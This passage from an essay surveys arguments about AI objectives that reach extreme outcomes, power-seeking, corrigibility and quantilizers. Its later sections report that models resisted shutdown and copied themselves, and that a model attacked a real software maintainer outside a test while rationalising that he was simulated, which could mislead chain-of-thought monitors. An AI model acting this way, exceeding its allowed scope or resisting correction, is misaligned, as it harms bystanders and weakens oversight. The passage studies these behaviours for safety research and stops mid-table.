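The finding has little bearing on badly chosen objectives, because the experiments didn't include any. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two gaps, one between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the other between that objective and what its designers intended. Unforeseen maximums belong to the second gap, which they believe was negligible in their tasks because the tasks had clear right answers. Where an objective is poorly specified, they worry that this gap would account for most of the remaining error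 as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. In their summary of the research, they therefore conclude that people should worry relatively *more* about reward hacking.

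## When an extreme outcome becomes a catastrophe

Nobody came to harm from the 500 gallons of vinegar on Dantzig's menu, because the computer could only print a list and he could cross things off it. For an extreme solution to become a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, on the scale of human extinction, four more things have to be true:

1. A system pursues one fixed objective as hard as it can.
2. The objective omits something vital to people, or gives it far too little weight.
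3. The system can reach outcomes that destroy this vital thing, and those outcomes score highest.
4. Nobody stops the system in time.

Dantzig's program met the first two conditions, since it maximised dry weight and had no limit on salt. It could not meet the third, and Anne would have prevented the fourth.

### A goal that mentions no humans

The best-known example in which all four premises hold is the paperclip maximiser, which Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, credits to a 2003 paper by Bostrom. It is a machine far more capable than people, and its only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Because its objective doesn't mention people, it gains nothing from either hurting them or leaving them the resources they need to survive.

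People use steel, electricity and land that the machine could put towards paperclips, and they live on top of a planet that is about a third iron by mass. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's terms, human survival is an attribute that the proxy leaves out and that competes with it for resources, so the machine drives survival to its lower bound. The iron in human bodies would hardly matter. A person contains about four grams, enough for about four paperclips, and the iron in all eight billion of us amounts to roughly ten minutes of the world's steel production.

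Bostrom and others argue that some things help with so many goals, not only making paperclips, that agents with very different goals are likely to pursue them. This idea is known as *instrumental convergence*. The usual examples are staying in operation, keeping one's goals unchanged, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, quotes Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. In many situations, even such an AI would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources.

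The thought experiment simply assumes all four premises, so it gives no idea how likely any of them is.

### Whether real agents maximise

Few of the agents we know pursue a single objective. People want many things, and they follow rules that limit what they will do to get them. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of someone who won't lie today, even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. This person judges each action as it comes, whereas an agent that wanted to minimise its total number of lies would tell the one lie now.

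Yudkowsky has long argued that powerful agents will behave like maximisers, because agents with inconsistent preferences lose out. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with what it had at the start, but less money. Carlsmith is not persuaded, because an honest person doesn't need to have circular preferences at any given moment, and a small theoretical loss puts little pressure on anyone to change. He suggests that people who want to succeed often gain more from a public speaking class than from making their preferences consistent. Tarsney also doubts the argument, although his own proofs assume that agents maximise.

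Carlsmith takes a commercial reason more seriously. Companies will want AIs that can pursue results over years, such as making money, and rules against breaking the law can get in the way. But a few years is far shorter than the whole future of the universe, and an AI that pursues profit only because someone told it to might also stop when told to.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give another reason in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect AIs to have a huge mixture of preferences, and at least one of these will probably be open-ended, meaning the AI can always satisfy it slightly better by using more matter and energy. If an AI had 100 preferences, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of being open-ended, the chance that at least one was open-ended would be 99.4 per cent. So an AI with mostly modest goals could still have an unlimited use for resources. Carlsmith replies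 that one such preference gives the AI a reason to take more resources, but its other preferences might outweigh that reason.

The objective also has to stay fixed. A maximiser seems to have a reason to protect its goals. A paperclip maximiser, for example, would expect fewer paperclips if it let someone reprogram it. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so isn't failing to pursue any goal it has. This may show that changing goals isn't irrational, but the objection matters less for a machine that ranks every action by the number of paperclips it expects, because that machine will still rank reprogramming low.

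### How fragile value is

An objective could look nearly right and still omit something vital. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit human values in detail. Human value has many dimensions, and he thinks losing just one can be enough to make the whole future worthless ("A single blow and all value shatters"), though he doesn't say this of every dimension.

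His main example is a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it forever, everywhere it can reach. Another mind might enjoy feelings of discovery and friendship without discovering anything or having any friends. A third might make real discoveries but not be conscious, so nobody would enjoy them.

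Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind would not necessarily get bored. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but he says this justifies only a limited amount of exploration. Someone with 1,000 dinners ahead of them and no sense of boredom might try 30 restaurants and then eat the other 970 dinners at the best one. He considers the human taste for novelty for its own sake an accident of evolution.

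A friend who never got bored would merely be a little odd. The lack of boredom becomes disastrous only if we also assume that a single set of goals will shape everything within reach and push it to the highest-scoring arrangement.

Carlsmith examined this reasoning in a 2024 essay, *An even deeper atheism*. The closest thing to a formal argument he had seen was the extremal form of Goodhart's law. If two slightly different objectives diverge at the extremes, the best outcome under one might score no better under the other than a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith considers this argument far from conclusive because it doesn't explain when or why the objectives diverge.

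He also repeats Katja Grace's point that Yudkowsky's examples involve very specific kinds of slight difference, each of which deletes a whole dimension of value. In the recommendation system example, deleting two attributes left people worse off than before, but underweighting them by a factor of up to nearly seven did not.

The essay's main point is that the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with endlessly repeated bliss, or with pleasant experiences that have no contact with reality, two futures Yudkowsky considers worthless. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. They agree on many everyday questions, but with unlimited power the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would be content to leave it empty.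 If slight differences in values are fatal, then most people are paperclip maximisers by one another's standards, and someone whose values shift a little after reading a book couldn't trust their future self.

Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks many people, given total power, would create a future far better than paperclips. If he's right, value is less fragile than the argument implies, and some AIs' values might also be close enough to produce a good future. If he's wrong, the problem is giving *anyone* total power. Societies have never depended on everyone having the same values, and they limit what any one member can do.

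A defender of the argument could reply that people would converge on the same values if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He gives more weight to the reply that AIs differ from people far more than people differ from one another.

Yudkowsky now relies less on near misses. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says his book with Soares doesn't press the fragility thesis very hard because he thinks current technology is too crude to produce an AI that shares nearly all human values. He expects objectives that are partly right on the training examples but have a maximum elsewhere that is very different from what developers hoped for. That would be an unforeseen maximum caused by a large error, so the argument doesn't require value to be fragile.

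Carlsmith accepts that AIs maximising long-term outcomes would produce a nearly worthless future if their values weren't exactly right. He has seen no comparable argument about AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power. Recognising a cat takes a less exact concept than creating the most catlike image possible. Similarly, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty may both refuse to tell the same dangerous lie.

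### How much misalignment it takes

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, agrees that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it is no threat to humanity. Thorstad thinks that catastrophe requires something much stronger, and gives two examples:

- In *catastrophic underweighting*, the AI considers some forms of human disempowerment much less bad than it should.
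- In *rapid swamping*, the AI values another goal so highly that an achievable amount of it outweighs the harm of disempowering people.

Suppose disempowering humanity should count as −1,000,000 points and curing a disease as 100. An AI that counted disempowerment as only −10 would have the first fault, and would disempower humanity to cure one disease. An AI that counted disempowerment correctly, but also gave itself a point for every paperclip, would have the second fault if disempowering humanity let it make more than a million extra paperclips.

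Thorstad argues that the usual evidence doesn't establish misalignment on this scale. In one standard case, an agent trained to open chests with keys also learned to seek the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. This was a real failure, but of a very simple system in a game. He also thinks language models understand morality too well to make such errors easily, which is a separate dispute.

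He is right that examples like the keys don't show catastrophic misalignment. But swamping is less far-fetched than it sounds if the objective is open-ended. The Earth contains enough iron for about 2 × 10²⁷ one-gram paperclips. A machine could consider disempowering humanity as bad as losing a billion billion paperclips, and the iron would still outweigh that loss two billion times over. If paperclips could never be worth more than 1,000 points in total, however, no number of them would outweigh a penalty of 1,000,000 points. The risk of swamping therefore depends heavily on whether training produces goals whose value keeps growing with resources, and the agent with the keys is little evidence either way.

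*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that misalignment could lead to takeover, because disempowering humanity would be useful for a wide range of misaligned goals. It considers the objection that specialised behaviour may usually serve a goal better than a general strategy of seeking power, and concludes that people should at least take the argument for takeover seriously. Thorstad could accept that, since he claims only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion. He wants a case strong enough to justify the attention governments now give the risk. Tarsney asks for less, saying that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

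### When seizing power pays

An agent can find power useful and still be unwilling to take it at everyone else's expense. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law.

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues studied the question mathematically by comparing different ways of assigning rewards. Suppose a machine can either shut down or stay on and settle in one of two other states. There are six ways to assign the scores 1, 2 and 3 to the three states, and in four of them the machine must stay on to reach the highest-scoring state. With 99 other states instead of two, this would be true of 99 per cent of the possible assignments. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of others.

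Thorstad responds by imagining that the machine can also enter Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. Once there, it can do things like count sheep, but it can never leave. If Dreamland has enough states, the same counting method implies that most agents will go there. So either the danger is easy to remove or counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour.

He also objects that the count leaves out where an agent's values come from. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives an equally valid assignment, but that doesn't mean he could easily have ended up with those values. Likewise, training doesn't assign rewards at random. This is a strong objection to using the theorem as a forecast.

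Tarsney was responding to an earlier paper of Thorstad's, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), when he tried to rescue part of the idea. He considers agents with randomly chosen objectives and asks which options most of them would prefer. Often there is no general answer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers:

- It can rule out one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely.
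- It can raise the chance of one outcome to 25 per cent and leave each of the others at about 8 per cent.

Which power is greater depends on the agent's goals. An agent that wants only to avoid one outcome will choose the first power, because it removes that danger completely. If the agent instead likes only one outcome, it will choose the second, because the first would give it only an 11 per cent chance of getting what it wants.

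Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, is an exception. Most maximisers would seek it unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to give up a lot to get it. Tarsney doesn't claim that real AIs will have random goals or that they will be hard to align.

Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by considering how satisfied an AI would be if it behaved well, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, and how much it fears failure. Suppose an AI values good behaviour at 90, a successful takeover at 100 and a failed one at 0. It will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 90 per cent. If it also dislikes the necessary lies and violence enough to subtract 15 points, it won't attempt one even if success is certain. But if it is sure to succeed by a method it doesn't mind, it will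 take over to gain the extra ten points.

Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares generally assume this last situation, in which taking over has almost no downside for the AI. He says even an AI with perfect values would probably take over then, although it would use its power well. He doesn't think we should assume that AIs will be in such a dominant position, especially the intermediate systems that might help researchers make later ones safe.

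### Whether anyone could stop it

An AI that isn't dominant could still do great harm if nobody could switch it off. In 2014 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed that researchers look for ways to make AIs *corrigible*, meaning that they reliably cooperate with people who want to correct them. In *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, the institute argues that AIs won't become corrigible by themselves. An AI pursuing a goal has a reason to resist anything that would stop it, including correction.

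A commenter on *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* objected that this resistance should already have appeared. An Arbital page had predicted that an AI would start looking for ways to prevent its shutdown once it understood that it ran on a computer and couldn't act after being switched off. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, seemed to understand this, but the commenter doubted that anyone expected it to hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement.

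That counts against the prediction as Arbital stated it, but the prediction was partly right. Carlsmith reports that by late 2025, AIs had deceived people, tried to copy themselves elsewhere and resisted shutdown. They mostly did so for recognisable reasons, such as completing a task or being helpful, and he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue to pursue a strange long-term goal of its own. People have also stayed in control so far. OpenAI, for example, revoked its models' access to the internal system they had taken over.

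Other AIs might also stop a dangerous one. If many systems with different goals compete, none may have a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks that if seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out other good options, instrumental convergence may be of little use for predicting what AIs will do. This possibility seriously weakens any version of the argument that depends on one dominant machine.

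Competition among maximisers would not necessarily keep people safe. Carlsmith asks how much better off we would be if staple maximisers and thumbtack maximisers fought and traded with one another. Yudkowsky expects such machines to make deals with each other and leave people out, because people would have nothing to offer and no way to defend themselves. Carlsmith is sympathetic to that worry and concludes that good values need some real power behind them, though not total power.

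A commenter on his essay replied that this reasoning might prove too much. If adding powerful beings with different values always made our situation worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. The commenter was therefore not alarmed by the idea of 8 billion people living alongside 8 billion AIs that were on average nine times as powerful as a person, even though humanity would then hold only a tenth of the total power. The commenter made an exception for AIs that were warlike, poorly integrated into human culture or naturally inclined to unite against people.

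The comparison with population growth also depends on what the newcomers need. Human newcomers need food and breathable air, so even selfish ones have a reason to preserve both, and they can offer work in trade. Machines that made ten different kinds of office supplies would compete for iron and energy, but none would gain by protecting the air. People would survive in that world only if they could defend themselves, or if some powerful competitor valued them or needed something they could provide.

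## Whether a system that understands its instructions would avoid the extreme

Many people reject the argument about extremes. They think a system clever enough to carry out a disastrous plan, such as stripping the planet of its iron, would also understand what its designers meant, and so would choose a different plan.

The standard reply is that "the genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger, who then worked at MIRI. Knowing what someone meant doesn't by itself give a machine a reason to do it. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) quotes an illustration from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex to produce children don't suddenly find contraception abhorrent. They understand the process that gave them their desires but keep those desires. This reply answers some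 versions of the objection, but other versions already take its point into account.

### What counts as a smile

Hibbard's version was about the objective itself. He wrote that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser of human faces, voices and body language that was more accurate than any person, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by molecular pictures. Bensinger's slogan doesn't refute this, because the recogniser determines what the machine cares about, so the machine would pursue happiness if the recogniser identified it correctly.

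A machine built to Hibbard's plan would hold its knowledge of people in both a general model of the world and a separate recogniser, which would determine what scored points. The world model would improve as the machine learned, and would eventually include an excellent understanding of happiness. Engineers would have trained the recogniser earlier, on simpler machines. If the recogniser gave points for molecular faces, the machine could know exactly what people had wanted and still make molecular faces.

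Yudkowsky replied that Hibbard had confused telling two images apart with classifying them. A computer can easily tell images apart by comparing their pixels, but whether an image counts as a smile depends on what the person asking wants. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint. A molecular face seemed obviously wrong to Hibbard because he knew what he wanted his machine to do.

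Examples can't convey all of that. Suppose objects differ in three yes-or-no features, which makes eight kinds of object. A concept includes or excludes each kind, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible concepts. Labelled examples of five kinds leave eight concepts, and the examples give no reason to prefer one of these over another. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible black-and-white images 256 pixels square, so the number of possible concepts is 2 raised to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶. A machine's conclusions about new images therefore depend on its built-in tendency to generalise in some ways and not others, which researchers call its *inductive bias*.

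The machine may still generalise well despite this count, since children face the same multitude of concepts and learn what a smile is. But Yudkowsky also pointed out that some new cases are hard for people too. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece couldn't teach a machine whether switching off life support is murder, because nobody in ancient Greece was on life support. A more accurate recogniser wouldn't help with a question that people haven't settled, and a superintelligence would create many such questions.

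In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky answered that the machine might then maximise the agreement too, by mass-producing things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms.

### The Maverick Nanny

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argued that a machine that took its instructions so literally would be too incoherent to be dangerous. His title refers to a scenario in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous dopamine drip. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed something like this, so Loosemore found it odd to call a machine that did so superintelligent.

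Loosemore thought these stories relied on a hidden assumption, which he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, that the machine can't consider that the reasoning behind its conclusions might be wrong. He argued that any machine clever enough to be unstoppable would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities contained errors and that it had cut its searches short. When its programmers protested about the drip, it would have strong evidence of a mistake. He expected such a machine to notice the contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to remove it.

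His argument works if the machine's goal is to do what its programmers meant, because their protest is then evidence about the goal. But if the goal is to maximise measured pleasure, the machine may be right that drips produce the most pleasure, and the protest gives it no reason to doubt that. A machine can accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong without treating its goal as one of those beliefs.

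A machine that doubts its own judgement might still choose the extreme. Suppose an ordinary good life scores 6 and life on a drip scores 9, but the machine sees a 10 per cent chance that it has misjudged the drip and that it is worth nothing. The drip's expected score is 8.1, so the machine still chooses it. It would choose the ordinary life only if it put the chance of error above a third.

Loosemore also suggested adding code that compares the machine's goals with what the programmers say they intended. He quoted a 2011 reply by Yudkowsky, who argued that if the machine prefers its programmers to be satisfied with its code, it might satisfy them most fully by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that had to consult its programmers before acting would rewire them first. The two disagree partly because they have different machines in mind. Loosemore's question is reasonable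 if the check is a fixed step that the machine can't skip or alter, while Yudkowsky's worry applies if the programmers' satisfaction is a quantity for the machine to increase.

Loosemore preferred a design he called *swarm relaxation*, in which huge numbers of simple elements settle on a compromise between many weak constraints. No single statement of the goal controls such a system, so one badly worded statement can't ruin it. He counted about seven billion humans as working examples, and no human-level machines of the logical kind. Today's language models are neural networks, which are much closer to his preferred design than to the logical one. This counts in his favour, and it makes the models' behaviour a fair test of whether such a design avoids disasters caused by following instructions too literally.

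### A quick cure for cancer

In 2019 Russell imagined asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours, the system has read all the biomedical literature and proposed millions of untested compounds. Within weeks, it has given every living person several tumours, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds.

Thorstad tried the example on GPT-4o, which he considered far from the best model available. He asked it to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this as its only aim, and it listed sensible strategies. When he asked if it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, replying that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering, not to cause unnecessary harm. Thorstad draws on a 2023 argument by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini that language models understand morality well enough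 to be much less prone to exploiting a badly stated goal.

This does undermine the comparison with a literal genie. Russell's system receives "cure cancer quickly" as a function to maximise, whereas a language model receives it as a sentence and interprets it using what it has learned about how people use such sentences. Its user therefore doesn't have to list everything else that matters. The user of Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump would have had to, because the device had none of this background.

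But the model was shaped by the rewards developers used in training, not by the user's sentence, and those rewards are proxies. A coding agent may understand that its user wants working software, while its training has rewarded it for passing tests. The unforeseen maximum can then arise in the training reward, however well the model understands the request.

Thorstad's question was also easy because he described the terrible option himself, so the model only had to recognise it as terrible. Designers worry about options that nobody has described, which might look like a promising next step to an agent halfway through a long task. The model's answer is evidence about its moral knowledge, but weak evidence about what it would do.

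### Values that people can look up

Barnett accepts the standard reply but still thinks that MIRI should be more optimistic. He divides the problem into finding an explicit function that ranks outcomes about as well as an average person would, and building an AI that cares about maximising it. He argues that GPT-4 went a long way towards solving the first part, since people could describe an outcome to it and usually get a sensible judgement back. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cared about maximising such a function.

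It matters to his argument that people can see the judgements. A machine that understood human values might still misreport them or not report them at all. GPT-4 gave its judgements in plain text, so designers could in principle use them as part of another system's objective.

MIRI's defenders told Barnett that they had only ever considered the second part hard. He replied by citing MIRI's earlier statements. In 2016 Soares had written that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a talk the following year, he described the sorcerer's apprentice's broom, which keeps filling a cauldron until it causes a flood, as a fairly realistic picture of AI. The first problem he named was that the broom's objective left out other things its master cared about. Barnett doesn't expect AIs in the near future to fail dramatically at filling a cauldron.

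He suspects that MIRI expected machines to master language only shortly before they became dangerous, too late for anyone to make use of that ability. In 2010 Yudkowsky had approvingly repeated a remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Bensinger later acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language models so early. Events have favoured the optimists on this point, since researchers have had years to work with systems that understand ordinary moral judgements and can't take over the world.

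Barnett has already conceded that a system may be one that "knows, but doesn't care", so that objection doesn't answer him. A more serious problem is that his own definition of the first part requires a function that a machine could optimise *safely*, and sensible verdicts on ordinary outcomes don't establish that. Gao and colleagues' proxy reward models were also useful guides until a language model was optimised too hard against them. One critic of Barnett similarly argued that the objective has to become more exact as the optimiser becomes more powerful.

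Barnett thinks it unreasonable to demand better-than-human judgement. He notes that Yudkowsky's essay on wishes requires only the judgements a person would already make. But people make those judgements about outcomes they understand. An optimiser searching for plans that people rate highly may find one that sounds wonderful but turns out to be terrible, and an average person could easily approve it. Barnett's evidence shows that ordinary human values are much easier to get into a machine than many people had expected, but not that the machine's judgements would stay reliable when a powerful optimiser searches for plans they rate highly.

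### The most facelike image

In 2022 Katja Grace used faces as an analogy for human values. Faces are complicated, and nobody could write down all the rules for a realistic one, yet neural networks had learned to generate convincing faces without leaving out anything important. She suggested that machines might learn values equally well. Soares replied that the test was to ask such a system for the most facelike thing possible.

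Other researchers objected that image generators don't work that way. A generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and setting all the numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal human face. Soares's defenders answered that the most probable face was irrelevant, because someone who wants a brilliant essay wants the one that scores highest on quality, not the most typical one. The comparable request is for the image that a face recogniser scores highest, and such searches had produced the static-like pictures that fooled recognisers in 2015.

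Both sides were right about the kind of system they had in mind. Suppose a recogniser gives an ordinary photograph of a face a score of 0.99 and some pattern of static a score of 0.999. A maximiser will choose the static. A generator guided by the recogniser can instead weight each image's score by how likely that image is to occur. If the static is a billion times less likely than the photograph, the generator will produce it about a billionth as often, because its score is only slightly higher.

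A guided generator avoids the strange maximum by staying close to what is typical, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model close to its starting point. One of Soares's defenders argued that this would handicap an AI that had to make plans. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would produce poor or nightmarish faces when a recogniser guided it towards them. A plan to do something nobody has done is missing from the training data in the same way. An opponent replied that a planning system could retrain on its own results and learn to do new things step by step.

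Grace's example is good evidence that networks can learn a complicated concept without dropping a vital part of it. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument from the number of possible concepts, since the networks' inductive bias evidently suits faces. The example is much weaker evidence that a machine would be safe if it searched for whatever scores highest on the concept it had learned.

### Turner's brother

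Alex Turner, who led the 2021 work on power-seeking, doubts that a sensible agent would carry out such a search. He points out that he wants his brother to have a good life by his brother's own standards, though his idea of those standards is presumably imperfect. If strong optimisation turned every imperfection into a disaster, a vastly more intelligent Turner would create a future that his brother deeply regretted, a prediction Turner thinks is plainly wrong.

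He accepts that if he rated an enormous number of plans and took the highest-rated one, the optimizer's curse would apply and the result could be worse than doing nothing. But he knows this, so he wouldn't make decisions that way. An agent that understands Goodhart's curse can use its judgement to make choices without searching for the inputs that its judgement overrates most.

Commenters objected that Turner's ability to notice that his plans had drifted from his brother's wishes is also imperfect, so it might not warn him. They added that many people in the past sincerely wanted the best for their families but held religious or political ideas that would have been disastrous with unlimited power behind them. But one commenter thought that Turner's care for his brother might already be accurate in the way that matters. "Whatever my brother values" could be a simple thing to care about even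 if the values themselves are complicated, and someone who cares about it will correct mistakes as they learn more.

Introspection is weak evidence about how anyone would behave with superhuman intelligence. Turner does show that an agent can be competent without picking the top plan from an endless list, but the dangerous search can also happen outside the agent. Training samples many variations in a model's behaviour and reinforces those that earn the most reward. A model could therefore learn to exploit an error in its developers' tests without ever comparing many plans itself.

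### What models say and what they do

Thorstad's exchange with GPT-4o tested only a model's words. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case where a model's actions differed sharply from its words. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how AISI asked the company's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The worst was an attempted attack on a software project whose maintainer had no connection to the test. It caused no real-world harm, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

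One possible explanation was that the model didn't realise the maintainer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the situation in simulation. They gave the model more and more information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and either let it carry on with the task or asked it directly about attacking.

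After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope, but it still attacked in every replay after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 replays. Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models.

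Beigi and colleagues' coding experiment points the same way, since their model's ability to recognise cheating solutions didn't stop it from cheating.

These results rule out the simplest form of the objection, that a system which can recognise harm will avoid it, but they don't fit Bensinger's slogan neatly either. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems, so the models often seem not to have applied what they knew. Mythos 5 also frequently argued, on poor grounds, that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. A system completely indifferent to harm would have had little need for these excuses.

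Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They suggest that Mythos 5's training in good conduct may have carried over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without knowing more about the training. They also warn that such reasoning makes oversight harder, because a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought may accept the justification given there.

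Carlsmith is more hopeful about AIs that follow instructions. He thinks they mainly need a firm disposition to reject options such as breaking free of human control. Mythos 5 could identify an option it ought to reject, but it did so reliably only when asked. Carlsmith's approach requires an AI to reject the bad option during the task, when that option is also the most useful one.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, April 2026) is more reassuring, reporting no confirmed research sabotage by four frontier models. However, sabotage would have hindered the research, whereas Mythos 5's attack was a way to complete its task. Models may therefore be more likely to ignore what they know about harm when the harmful option helps them succeed.

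Not all models behave this way. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13 per cent. In AISI's replays, the newer Claude Opus 5.5 didn't attack at all. Part of that improvement may be because Opus 5.5 was more suspicious that its alignment was being tested, since models that suspect this generally don't attack. If so, it might behave worse on a real task that didn't look like a test.

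## Ways to stop short of the maximum

Mythos 5 could recognise a harmful attack and still carry it out, so a system's understanding alone isn't a reliable safeguard. Researchers have therefore looked for designs that stay away from the maximum even when the objective is wrong. Most of these designs either make the agent choose less greedily or penalise it for unusual behaviour. They all give up some performance and need designers to supply something extra, such as examples of safe behaviour or a way to tell when things are getting worse.

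### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed the *quantilizer*, which picks at random from the better part of a trusted range of actions, in a paper for a 2016 workshop. It works in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution, which gives every action a probability. This might be how likely a person would be to take each action in the same situation.
2. Rank the actions by their expected score on the objective.
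3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction *q* of the probability, and discard the rest.
4. Pick one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

If *q* is 1, the agent imitates the trusted distribution. As *q* shrinks towards zero, the agent comes closer to always taking the best action a person might take.

The remaining actions had a total probability of *q*, so the last step makes each of them 1/*q* times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, the expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times that of the trusted distribution. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilizing is the best strategy that keeps expected harm within this limit.

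Suppose one trusted action in a million is disastrous. With *q* = 0.01, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of taking a disastrous action on each choice, even if all the disastrous actions score highest on the objective, in which case a maximiser would always take one. The designers don't have to know which actions are disastrous, or why.

The next table compares the risk with the benefit, assuming the scores of trusted actions follow a normal distribution. Average scores are in standard deviations above the score of a typical trusted action.

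| *q* | Average score | Highest possible chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4.0 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.000001 | 4.9 | certain |

Moving from imitation to the top tenth gains the most and adds little risk. Narrowing from the top hundredth to the top ten-thousandth gains another 1.3 standard deviations but allows a hundred times the risk.

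A quantilizer limits how much more likely each action can become, while a KL penalty limits only an average across actions. The policy that got around the KL penalty made huge rewards ten trillion times as likely, which no reasonable *q* would allow. The same limit helps with Armstrong's worry that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because a quantilizer that imitates people will rarely build one if people hardly ever do.

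### Where the quantilizer's guarantee fails

The guarantee depends on the trusted distribution. If one trusted action in 50 is disastrous, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has no useful limit on its risk. The guarantee also limits brilliant actions as much as terrible ones. AlphaGo estimated a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play Move 37, so a quantilizer based on that estimate, with *q* = 0.01, would have played it at most 1 per cent of the time.

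The risk grows when an agent makes many choices. An agent that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one in 10,000 risk of disaster, has a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster, compared with about 1 per cent for the trusted distribution. The added risk can also multiply when a disaster takes several steps. If people take each of five steps one time in ten, they complete the sequence once in 100,000 attempts. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 could take every step with certainty and cause the disaster every time.

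One remedy is to quantilize once, over whole plans, so that the limit of 1/*q* applies to the complete sequence of actions. But the agent must then finish its chosen plan without improving on it along the way. Designers also need a trusted distribution of long plans, which is harder to obtain than one of single actions.

The guarantee also assumes that the effects omitted from the objective can only be harmful. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined cases in which they can also be good. Suppose the omitted effects are worth +1,000 for half of the trusted actions and −1,000 for the other half. They average zero, so the trusted distribution looks harmless. But if the objective ranks the bad half higher, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 picks only bad actions and loses 1,000. Carey proved that if the omitted effects have no limit in either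 direction, only pure imitation has any guarantee. This is a serious restriction for actions with far-reaching consequences, whose good and bad effects may both be very large.

Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people performing three simulated tasks.

| Task | Proxy | What an ordinary optimiser did |
|---|---|---|
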